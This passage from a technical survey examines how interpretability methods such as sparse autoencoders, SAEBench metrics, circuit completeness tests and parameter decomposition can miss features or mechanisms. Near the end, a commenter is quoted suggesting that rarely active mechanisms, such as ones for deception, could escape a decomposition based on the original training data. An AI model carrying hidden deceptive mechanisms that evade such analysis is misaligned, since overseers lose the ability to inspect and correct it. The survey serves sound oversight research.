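Missing features can also end up in the nonlinear part of the error. Suppose they account for 10 percent of the variance of x, are uncorrelated with the rest of x, and, like the rest, are spread equally over all directions. A linear map cannot separate their contribution from the rest of x, so it predicts only 10 percent of their variance. The other 90 percent of their variance would count as nonlinear error, even though it comes entirely from ordinary one-direction features. A large linear part is therefore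 evidence that the SAE misses particular directions, but features may still be missing when the nonlinear part is large.

*Resurrecting the Salmon (2025)* applies the same method to SAEs trained only on clinical text. Their errors on Gemma 2 9B were smaller and less linearly predictable than those of the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, which suggests that the general SAEs missed features that a dictionary can learn. The clinical SAEs also covered a narrower range of text, so they may have needed fewer codes.

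## Scoring against an incomplete list of concepts

Researchers can also choose concepts that a language model very likely represents, such as French text or the country a city is in, label examples of each, and check whether an SAE has codes for them. The resulting list of factors contains only the concepts that somebody thought to label.

### What SAEBench measures

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the standard suite of such tests. It combines eight metrics, each measuring a property that users of SAEs care about.

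Sparse probing tests whether a few codes track a concept, such as positive sentiment. The evaluator compares each code's average activation on texts with and without positive sentiment, keeps the k codes whose averages differ most, and trains a linear probe on them. The score is the probe's accuracy on new texts, usually with k between 1 and 5.

RAVEL tests whether editing the codes can change one fact without changing others. The evaluator encodes the words "Paris" and "Tokyo" and trains a mask that selects which of Tokyo's code values to copy into Paris's code. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages a cause score, for changing the intended attribute, and an isolation score, for leaving the others unchanged.

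Automated interpretation starts from the codes instead. One language model reads texts that activate a randomly chosen code and writes a description of the code. A second model uses the description to predict which other texts activate the code, and the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

None of these tests can count features that nobody listed. Sparse probing and RAVEL average over the chosen concepts, so an SAE could lack every other feature without affecting either score. Automated interpretation needs no list of concepts, but it samples only from the codes the SAE has, so deleting a random half of them would not change the SAE's expected interpretation score.

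The share of listed concepts that have a code is probably higher than the share of all the model's features that have one. People label concepts that they can name and find examples of, and these are probably more common than most features. SAEs recover common features best. If the listed concepts were a random sample of the model's features, the first share would estimate the second, and a sample of 113 concepts, the number in a later version of sparse probing called sae-probes, would give a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

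Two other SAEBench metrics measure what happens when the evaluator sets codes to zero. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), a probe learns to predict profession from data in which profession and gender always coincide. The evaluator zeroes the codes most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's gender bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the evaluator zeroes the codes for one profession and checks whether the probe for that profession loses more accuracy than the probes for others. Karvonen and colleagues say both metrics test "completeness", meaning that a small set of codes fully captures a given concept. As with the completeness score in DCI, the word does not mean that the SAE has every feature.

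### Noise and training

Chanin audited six of the suite's evaluations in May 2026, first running each one five times with different random seeds. Every run used the same Gemma 2 2B SAE, with about 65,000 codes, so any variation in the score came from the evaluation itself.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
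| Sae-probes, 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 codes removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 codes removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies when a researcher scores two SAEs once each. If s is the standard deviation, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 s. Because s comes from five runs, the 95 percent threshold uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives 2.78 × √2 s = 3.93 s. For TPP, the threshold is larger than the score.

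RAVEL's cause and isolation scores each vary by almost 0.02 between runs, but their average varies by only 0.001. When one score rises, the other must therefore fall by about as much. This trade-off differs from run to run and is not visible in the average.

Chanin's appendix also gives scores for an SAE with about 16,000 codes on the same layer. The narrower of the two SAEs scored higher, 0.756 against 0.722 at k = 1, and on sae-probes the two were equal at 0.763. If sparse probing measured how many features a dictionary contains, we would expect the wider SAE to do at least as well. Feature splitting and absorption could explain these results, since both can leave a wide SAE without any one code that covers a broad concept.

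In a second check, Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points during training. Scores for sparse probing and automated interpretation rose over training, as did RAVEL's average, while TPP fell for all four SAEs when the evaluator removed 50 or more codes, and SCR fell for two of them at the standard setting of 10 codes. A researcher who trusted TPP and SCR in those cases would prefer an SAE with less training.

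The scores did much worse on SAEs that resembled one another. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. Of 34 scores, only seven clearly distinguished the variants from noise: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL's average. For nine scores, every seed produced a different winner. Picking winners at random would give about 13 such scores, so this count is no worse than chance. Still, a paper comparing similar SAEs from one training run each could easily report a winner that would change with another seed.

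### Features inside and outside the dictionary

A steady score can still measure the wrong thing. To check this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 codes, on the synthetic activations of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which contain 16,384 known features. Chanin assumes that each SAE learns roughly the 4,096 most common features and has no codes for the other 12,288.

Each sparse probing task tests whether a given feature, or a combination of two or three features, is active. The combinations imitate concepts such as "the letter L", which a model might represent as a capital L or a lowercase one. Chanin then measured how closely each benchmark's ranking of the SAEs agreed with their ranking by MCC, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (perfect agreement).

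| Test | Common features | Features assumed missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combinations, k = 16 | 0.87 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 codes removed | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, 500 codes removed | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, 10 codes removed | 0.65 | not tested |
| SCR, 500 codes removed | −0.64 | not tested |

Chanin treats the last column as a negative control, because a score shouldn't track an SAE's quality on features the SAE doesn't represent. Sparse probing roughly passes this control and TPP fails it. SCR has no negative control because the rarer features are almost never active together. Chanin recommends against using TPP or SCR.

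Sparse probing can separate poor SAEs from good ones, but it cannot rank the good ones. At k = 16, its accuracy on single common features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their MCC values differed by up to 0.23.

The audit also includes a "perfect oracle", an artificial SAE whose decoder contains the exact directions of the 4,096 most common features and whose encoder returns their exact strengths. Its MCC over matched pairs is therefore 1, even though it lacks three-quarters of the features and omitting any of them loses information. Its MCC over the full list would be 0.25.

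SCR ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, which exposed a fault in SCR. But a benchmark that agreed perfectly with MCC would give the oracle the highest possible score. The audit can therefore show whether a benchmark measures the quality of the codes an SAE has, but not whether the benchmark detects missing features.

To detect them, an evaluator could compare the SAE's accuracy on the rarer features with that of a probe on the activations. The tasks would need changing first, because they contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Suppose an SAE has a code for a parent feature but none for its child, which is active only when the parent is. The parent's code is then on in every positive example. If it is also on in 5 percent of the negative ones, it alone classifies 97.5 percent of the examples correctly. But if the child occurs in 1 percent of the original data,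 only 17 percent of the parent code's activations there coincide with the child. If the negative examples were taken from cases where the parent is active, the code's accuracy would fall to about 50 percent.

Chanin found signs of this kind of leakage. In the standard synthetic data, the agreement between MCC and sparse probing on single missing features was 0.23 when the comparison included the oracle and some degraded SAEs. It rose to 0.73 when features were active 1.5 times as often, and to 0.67 when their strengths varied more. Chanin's explanation is that a probe can predict missing features from codes correlated with them, just as R² can be high for a dropped factor. Each variation used only nine SAEs, so the exact values are uncertain.

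### SAEs with random parts

Another way to test a benchmark is to run it on an SAE that has had little chance to learn features. Korznikov and colleagues did this in February 2026, after a synthetic test in which most kinds of SAE reconstructed the activations fairly well but recovered few of the true features. They measured recovery by finding the closest code to each true feature, so features the SAE missed lowered the score.

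A rough calculation shows how an SAE can reconstruct activations without the right features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the sizes used in that test, the best match for any given vector has a cosine of about 0.35 and so explains about 12 percent of its variance. Twenty directions chosen one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained, together explain roughly 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 90 percent, even if none of them is a true feature.

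Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with some parts of the SAE held at or near random values. One baseline fixes the decoder at random directions, and another fixes the encoder instead. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at least 0.8. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 codes, 160 of them active at a time.

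| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In automated interpretation, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that good scores on current metrics do not establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

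It is too strong to say that the baselines match the trained SAEs. No single baseline comes close on every metric, and the abstract uses different baselines for different metrics. In the paper's tests across three layers and two kinds of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing at k = 1, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. The remaining comparisons don't establish equality either, because there were only three seeds per SAE.

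The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. Sparse probing uses only the codes, and when the decoder is frozen, the encoder is still fully trained. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature. But a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far above the cosine of about 0.02 that two random directions typically have in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

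Chanin used a stricter control with a random encoder, a random decoder, and the same number of active codes as the trained SAE. In a second control, Chanin kept the trained encoder and shuffled the decoder's directions among the codes.

| SAE | Sparse probing, k = 5 | Automated interpretation | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
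| Fully random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

The fully random SAE does clearly worse than the trained one on all three tests. This supports a milder conclusion than Korznikov and colleagues draw, which is that the metrics respond to training but an SAE can get part of each score without it. Guessing would score 0.5 in sparse probing, so the random SAE achieves about two-thirds of the trained one's improvement over guessing. Shuffling the decoder does not affect sparse probing or automated interpretation because neither uses the decoder.

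RAVEL's scale is also misleading because an edit that changes nothing would score 0.5 rather than 0, the average of 0 for cause and 1 for isolation. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Most likely, none of them could edit the facts at that layer, so their similar scores are weak evidence about which features they learned.

### Testing four concepts together

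Most tests of known concepts consider one concept at a time. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead labelled every sentence in a data set for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They generated the sentences from a grammar, which let them control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together in the training data. They tested SAEs on the small language models Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B.

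Their version of MCC finds the code that correlates best with each value of a concept, then averages over values and concepts. A concept without a code therefore lowers the score only if it is one of the four. For comparison, they also scored a random SAE, the model's raw activations, and supervised probes for each value.

The probes clearly beat the SAEs until the correlation between the two values reached about 0.9. The DCI scores help explain why. Informativeness was high, so the SAEs had kept nearly all the information about the four concepts. Disentanglement was also high, meaning that most codes represented one concept. But completeness was low, because each concept was spread over several codes, and probes generally needed about ten codes to reach their best accuracy. A researcher who saw only the MCC might have concluded that the SAEs were missing the concepts.

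Mueller and colleagues then changed the best code for each concept and measured the effect on the model. Changing one code often affected several of the four concepts, even though the DCI scores suggested that it belonged to only one. The effects of different codes hardly interacted, so codes can act independently of each other even when each influences more than one concept. The experiment could detect side effects only on the four labelled concepts, so a code that changed one of them and also the formality of the text would have looked selective.

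### The null floor of MCC

Scores on a list of concepts also need a chance baseline. In a finite sample, MCC is above 0 even when the codes are unrelated to the concepts, because the evaluator takes the best of m codes for each concept and some will correlate with it by chance.

Suppose a code and a factor are independent. Over n samples, their correlation r has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√n. If it is roughly normal, the probability that its absolute value exceeds some t is at most

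P(|r| > t) ≤ e^(−nt²/2).

Among m codes, the expected number above t is therefore at most m e^(−nt²/2). The largest correlation should lie near the value of t at which this number falls to 1, which is

t = √(2 ln m / n).

The number of factors d does not appear, because each factor has its own best code. This holds when m is much larger than d, because factors then rarely compete for the same code.

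Joshi and colleagues derive the same expression and warn that MCC is unreliable when m/n exceeds 0.1. But the formula depends on log m and n separately, so no fixed ratio can serve as a threshold.

| Codes (m) | Samples (n) | m/n | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 4,096 | 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 4,096 | 400 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 100 | 41 | 0.41 |

At a ratio of 0.1, the floor is a serious problem with 10 codes but negligible with 4,096. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations and a few hundred labelled samples, where the floor is about 0.2. That is worth correcting for, but it is far below the 0.83 they observed for pure noise at m/n = 0.5 in small simulations.

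The formula doesn't explain that 0.83. Joshi and colleagues call the formula a lower bound and attribute the excess partly to heavy tails at small n. But the heavy tails belong to the t-statistic calculated from a correlation. The correlation itself cannot exceed 1, and for normal data its tails are lighter than a normal distribution's. With ten codes, ten factors and 20 samples, the best code for each factor has an average correlation of about 0.42, and one-to-one matching can only lower this, so something else in the simulation must have raised the score. For normal data, the formula slightly overestimates the expected maximum, which with 4,096 codes is about 0.19 at n = 400 and 0.37 at n = 100.

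A high floor can hide missing concepts. Suppose an SAE with 4,096 codes perfectly recovers five of ten listed concepts and encodes nothing about the other five. With 100 samples, each missing concept will still correlate with some code at about 0.37 by chance, which raises the MCC over the list from 0.50 to nearly 0.7.

The m in the formula is the number of candidates from which the evaluator picks the best. *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (2025), which applies SAEs to models of galaxy images, matches each code to the best of 46 galaxy classes, so the classes are the candidates. It uses √(2 ln(2c)/(n − 1)) with c = 46, where the 2 inside the logarithm allows for positive and negative correlations. This gives a floor of 0.06 for 2,378 images and 0.01 for 76,061.

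### Computing a null baseline

The formula assumes that correlations are roughly normally distributed, an assumption that often fails for sparse codes and rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs in two of 1,000 texts, and each of 16,384 codes is active on one text chosen at random. About 33 codes will be active on one of the two texts by chance, and each will have a correlation of 0.71 with the concept, while the formula gives a floor of only 0.14.

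It is safer to estimate the floor from the data by shuffling:

1. Compute the score on the real codes and labels.
2. Shuffle the rows of labels, so that each text gets another text's labels, and recompute the score, including the search for the best codes.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and report the mean and the 95th percentile alongside the real score.

Shuffling whole rows preserves the correlations among the codes and among the concepts. If the samples are tokens, the evaluator should reassign labels between whole documents. Neighbouring tokens resemble one another, so 10,000 tokens from 20 documents provide far less independent evidence than 10,000 separate texts.

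Shuffling the labels gives an estimate of the score expected by chance. A wide encoder can beat that score on the same activations even if it is random, because its codes still carry some information about the input. The evaluator can measure this effect by scoring an untrained SAE with the same width and number of active codes, as Chanin did. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE, using several seeds, and comparing the gap between the SAE and the baselines on each metric separately.

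One way to report the result is to rescale the score so that the baseline becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

For Chanin's trained SAE, sparse probing at k = 5 gives an adjusted score of (0.858 − 0.744)/(1 − 0.744) = 0.45. The score would be 0.72 if the baseline were shuffled labels, which would give about 0.5 for balanced classes. A paper that reports an adjusted score therefore has to name the baseline.

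## Circuits and parameter components when the number of mechanisms is unknown

Even a complete list of a network's features would not explain how the network computes its output, so researchers also look for mechanisms, the parts of a trained network that carry out a computation. Nobody knows how many mechanisms a language model has. When an explanation leaves some out, it is unclear whether they do something no other part does or whether the listed mechanisms are enough without them.

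### Testing a circuit for missing parts

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that carries out a particular task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to work out who receives something in a sentence. For example, if Mary and John are in a shop and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They settled on 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between words.

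They measured performance by F, the average difference between the model's raw scores for the right name and the wrong one. For the full model M, F(M) = 3.56. To run a circuit C alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They then applied three criteria, in which C∖K is C without the parts in K.

- Faithfulness: the circuit performs like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
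- Completeness: the two stay alike when they lose the same parts, so |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there is some K such that removing v after K changes F noticeably.

Completeness here concerns missing parts, unlike the completeness score in DCI. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, A and B, either of which is enough to give the right answer. Let F be 1 if at least one works and 0 otherwise. A circuit C containing only A is perfectly faithful to the model M, since F(C) = F(M) = 1. But removing A from both gives F = 0 for the circuit and F = 1 for the model, which shows that the circuit omits B. A circuit containing both A and B passes the completeness test. Minimality also needs the set K, because removing A from this larger circuit has no effect unless B has been removed too.

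GPT-2 Small has such spare parts. Three heads, which Wang and colleagues call Name Movers, normally copy the answer to the end of the sentence. When they removed all three, F fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to their circuit. They suspect that the backups developed because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training.

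The full circuit reached 87 percent of the model's performance, a faithfulness gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer, had a gap of 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the circuit with more parts missing would look better. The completeness test revealed the difference when K was a random subset or a whole class of heads, because the simpler circuit then lost much more performance than the model did.

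The larger circuit failed a harder version of the test. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues also built K one part at a time to make the gap as large as possible. They found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original score, and gaps of similar size for the simpler circuit. Both circuits are therefore incomplete, and passing the test on a few random subsets is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

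### Many explanations for one network

Several circuits can also explain the same behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the exclusive-or of two inputs. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

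One neuron can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose its activation is A + B, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count anything above 0.5 as "true", and "A and B" if we raise the threshold to 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. They tried two:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

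To test a proposed location, they replaced the activations there with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 successful matches in total.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could enumerate circuits only in the last few layers, which were three neurons wide, and found 3,209 there.

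Some of these explanations may differ very little. The circuit search required only that a circuit give the right output, so it tested faithfulness but not completeness. In the example with two spare sub-circuits, it would count A, B and the pair as three explanations, while Wang and colleagues' test would reject A alone and B alone. The search also counts a circuit with one harmless extra connection as a new circuit. A stricter circuit criterion would not remove the 159 matches, however, because they had already passed an intervention test.

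Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to the worry that a network can have more than one explanation. One is that an explanation only has to help predict or control the network, so having several does no harm. Another is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity didn't single one out. They see more promise in requiring researchers to justify every part an explanation leaves out, or in requiring the explanation to pass several different kinds of test. They also allow that a unique answer may not exist, as with the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which treat different quantities as basic but make identical predictions. Their networks are tiny, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

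### Dividing up the weights

A circuit consists of ready-made parts such as heads and neurons, but a mechanism may be spread over many of them. Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights instead. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, comes from Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. If θ is the vector of all the network's weights, the method looks for C components of the same length that add up to it:

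θ = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C.

For each input, the method estimates how much every component contributes to the output. It keeps only the k largest contributors, where the researcher chooses k, and trains them to reproduce the output by themselves. A further penalty keeps each component simple, so that it involves few layers and few directions within each layer.

The researcher also has to choose C, the number of components. Since the components must add up to the whole network, choosing too few would force two or more mechanisms into one component rather than drop any. Braun and colleagues avoided this by starting with more components than they needed, because some become permanently inactive during training. They used 130 components for a network that computes 100 functions, and 200 for a two-layer version. They could pick these numbers because they had designed the task. Even so, when k exceeded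 the number of functions in use, the method spread one function over several components, and some components held parts of two functions.

They also tested the method on a small network that stores five features in two dimensions. Each column of its weight matrix should be one mechanism. For each column, they found the component whose corresponding column was closest in direction. The cosine similarity averaged 0.998, though the components' columns were about 11 percent too short. This score cannot detect too few components, because a single component equal to the entire matrix would match every column perfectly. The plots, in which each component contains one column, are better evidence that the method separated the mechanisms.

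Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed the need to choose k. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents,

W ≈ u_1v_1ᵀ + u_2v_2ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ,

each of which reads one direction (v) and writes one direction (u). For every input x, a small network estimates an importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1 for subcomponent c. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g_c(x) and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A penalty pushes the importances towards zero. If g_c(x) is zero, it should be possible to remove the subcomponent partly or completely without changing the output.

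In the five-feature network, the researchers gave the method 20 subcomponents. Five of them each recovered one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. When the researchers added a matrix that copies the two dimensions, the method correctly found two more subcomponents for it. The earlier method failed on this network.

The network with 100 functions gave a less clear-cut result. Both methods split its input matrix into 100 parts, one for each function. The earlier method also found 100 components in the output matrix, but the new one found 50 subcomponents that were active together, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey interpret as a single mechanism. They say they were unsure beforehand which answer was right, so this part of the test had no agreed ground truth.

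The count also depended on the strength of the importance penalty. A weak penalty gave several input subcomponents for each function, while a strong one split the output matrix into roughly one part per function. The strong penalty also made the decomposition worse at reproducing the network's output, which is a reason to reject that penalty even without knowing the right count. Researchers using this method don't have to choose k, but they do have to choose a penalty that affects the number of mechanisms found.

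### A language model with 10,000 subcomponents

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The previous version of their method tested only random partial removals of subcomponents, while this one also searches for the partial removals that do the most damage. The decomposition had 38,912 subcomponents available and used 9,972 of them, with an average of 205 important at each token.

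A separate test varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original. The number used, counted by a slightly different criterion, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which imitate a network's layers with sparse codes, used nearly all their available codes at both sizes tested. The stable subcomponent count is better evidence of a fixed number of parts than any of the sparse autoencoder results above. But even the smallest run had about 19,500 subcomponents available, nearly three times as many as it used, so the test does not show what happens when there are too few.

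The method puts any weights that its subcomponents fail to cover into a remainder, which it treats as removable on every input during training. If a needed mechanism ended up there, removing the remainder would damage the output. In the main decomposition, removing it barely raised the model's prediction loss, from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping only the subcomponents with non-zero importance at each token raised the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training computation. This suggests that the omissions that matter are mostly subcomponents that the method found but wrongly judged unimportant for a given token.

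A stable count can also be too low. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network with 64 circuits in which the circuits fall into groups of eight, and each group adds up to a matrix with one reading and one writing direction. A penalty on importance alone gives the method no reason to split the groups, so it could settle on eight subcomponents however many it was offered. They therefore add a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important. For importances of 0 or 1, a subcomponent that is important on n tokens in a batch costs an amount proportional to

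n log₂(1 + n).

If two circuits are each needed on a different 100 tokens, the new penalty is 200 × log₂ 201 = 1,530 for one merged subcomponent and 2 × 100 × log₂ 101 = 1,332 for two separate ones, so it favours splitting them. If both circuits are needed on the same 100 tokens, the penalty for merging them is only 666, so the method favours a single subcomponent wherever one is enough. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter also doubted that the method could yet separate two circuits that are active on nearly all tokens, although in theory it should.

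Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, and a mechanism that spans several matrices needs several subcomponents, so 9,972 is not the number of mechanisms either. Bushnaq and colleagues group the subcomponents in a separate step, which depends on a setting that they say they did not tune carefully.

### Backups and cancelling parts

Parameter decomposition and the completeness test miss different things. Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay about the same when any combination of unimportant parts is removed. Suppose parts A and B push the output by equal amounts in opposite directions. Removing both has no effect, but removing either one alone does, so the method has to treat both as important. The completeness test would pass a circuit that contains neither. It removes only parts of the circuit, so A and B would still cancel in the full model.

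| Relation between A and B | Remove one | Remove both | Completeness test | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | no effect | output fails | detects a missing backup | needs to mark only one as important |
| They cancel | output changes | no effect | passes a circuit without either | marks both as important |

With backups, the advantage is reversed. Marking A as important satisfies the decomposition's requirement, because B can then be removed without affecting the output. The list of used subcomponents may therefore omit B, unless B is needed for some other input.

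The decomposition only partly meets its own requirement. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of removals, the divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so removing supposedly unimportant parts had wrecked the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, but not complete robustness, because a thorough search can exploit slight interference from parts that play no real role. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, and suggest judging it by the removals researchers are likely to make.

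### When an intervention breaks a redundancy

A backup head starts to matter when someone removes the heads it can replace. Similarly, a redundant factor starts to matter when someone breaks the relation that made it redundant. In the resistor circuit, temperature determines resistance, so an encoder loses no information by keeping either temperature and current or resistance and current, and passive readings give no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

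Suppose an engineer replaces the 100-ohm resistor with a 200-ohm one of the same material. At 70 degrees and 0.5 amperes, its resistance is 240 ohms and the voltage across it is 120 volts. Someone who applies the old resistor's law to the codes would infer the following.

| Codes kept | Inferred voltage | Inferred temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and current | 60 volts (wrong) | 70 degrees |
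| Resistance and current | 120 volts | 370 degrees (wrong) |

Each omission now causes an error. If the new resistor stays in place, learning its law fixes both errors. If the engineer keeps changing resistors, no single law fits them all, and both omissions lose information. Changing only the current would not have revealed the problem, because that does not affect the relation between temperature and resistance.

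Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same point with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet can distinguish them. The paper's language-model example is an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. In theory, it can recover the concepts that change, but if sentiment and topic always change together, no code will represent either one separately.

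McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, simulates Mendel's experiments with peas. When hybrid plants with round yellow peas breed with each other, the four combinations of shape and colour appear in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory predicts this ratio, but so does a rule that ignores the parents and gives each dominant trait a probability of ¾. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant distinguishes the two explanations, because Mendel's theory then predicts equal numbers of all four combinations, while the other rule still predicts 9:3:3:1.

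McCormick also trained 60 neural networks to predict the offspring of this second cross. Among networks that fitted their own data about equally well, the average disagreement was 0.095 for those trained only on the first cross and 0.029 for those also trained on labelled data from other crosses. The second group's data included the second cross itself, so the result shows the value of running the right experiment, but not that its outcome could have been predicted.

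The data used to find a circuit matter too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits on one version of Wang and colleagues' task and tests them on others. In GPT-2, a circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 when they contained filler and −0.62 with three people. It scored 0.29 on another variant, higher than on the sentences used to find it. A score of 1 usually means that a circuit matches the full model, so this one was hardly faithful even on its own sentences. These results show that faithfulness depends on the test sentences, but they are weak evidence of how a good circuit would transfer.

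Rare mechanisms pose a related problem for parameter decomposition. In the test that varied the number of subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues counted a subcomponent as in use only if it was active at least once in a million tokens. A commenter on the Alignment Forum suggests that some mechanisms, such as ones for deception, might be rarely active on a model's original training data but much more active after further training. A decomposition based on the original data could miss them.

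### Stating the assumptions

Three position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should state what they assume when they claim to have found a mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claim: what occurs together, what changes after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case. Changing a circuit's activations and seeing the output change supports a claim at the second level, but does not show that the circuit is necessary or unique. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They judged each claim's strength by verbs such as "encodes", which many writers use loosely.

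They place necessity at the third level because it concerns the same input under different conditions. Claims about individual cases are easier to check in networks than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with a part removed, while a doctor cannot observe what would have happened to a patient without a drug. The remaining difficulty is that the result depends on what else the researcher removes, as the backup heads show.

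Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that abstracts state whether the paper makes a causal claim and what strategy supports it. They also want the main text to list the assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For circuits, the assumptions include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway and that the intervention doesn't activate dormant ones.

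None of the ten papers Lin and Liu audited had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for another 30, but their coders saw only abstracts and basic details, which cannot show what sections a paper contains. Their criticism of Wang and colleagues is also too harsh. They say the paper never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways, but Wang and colleagues define a test for missing parts, report the backup heads and admit that their circuit fails the hardest version of the test. Lin and Liu recommend gathering assumptions in one place, which the paper did not do.

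McCormick asks for a "mechanism card" that lists the assumptions and at least one result that would refute the claim. If several mechanisms still fit, authors should report all of them. The argument rests on a bound: if two mechanisms produce identical data but imply different answers to a question, any method that gives a single answer will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

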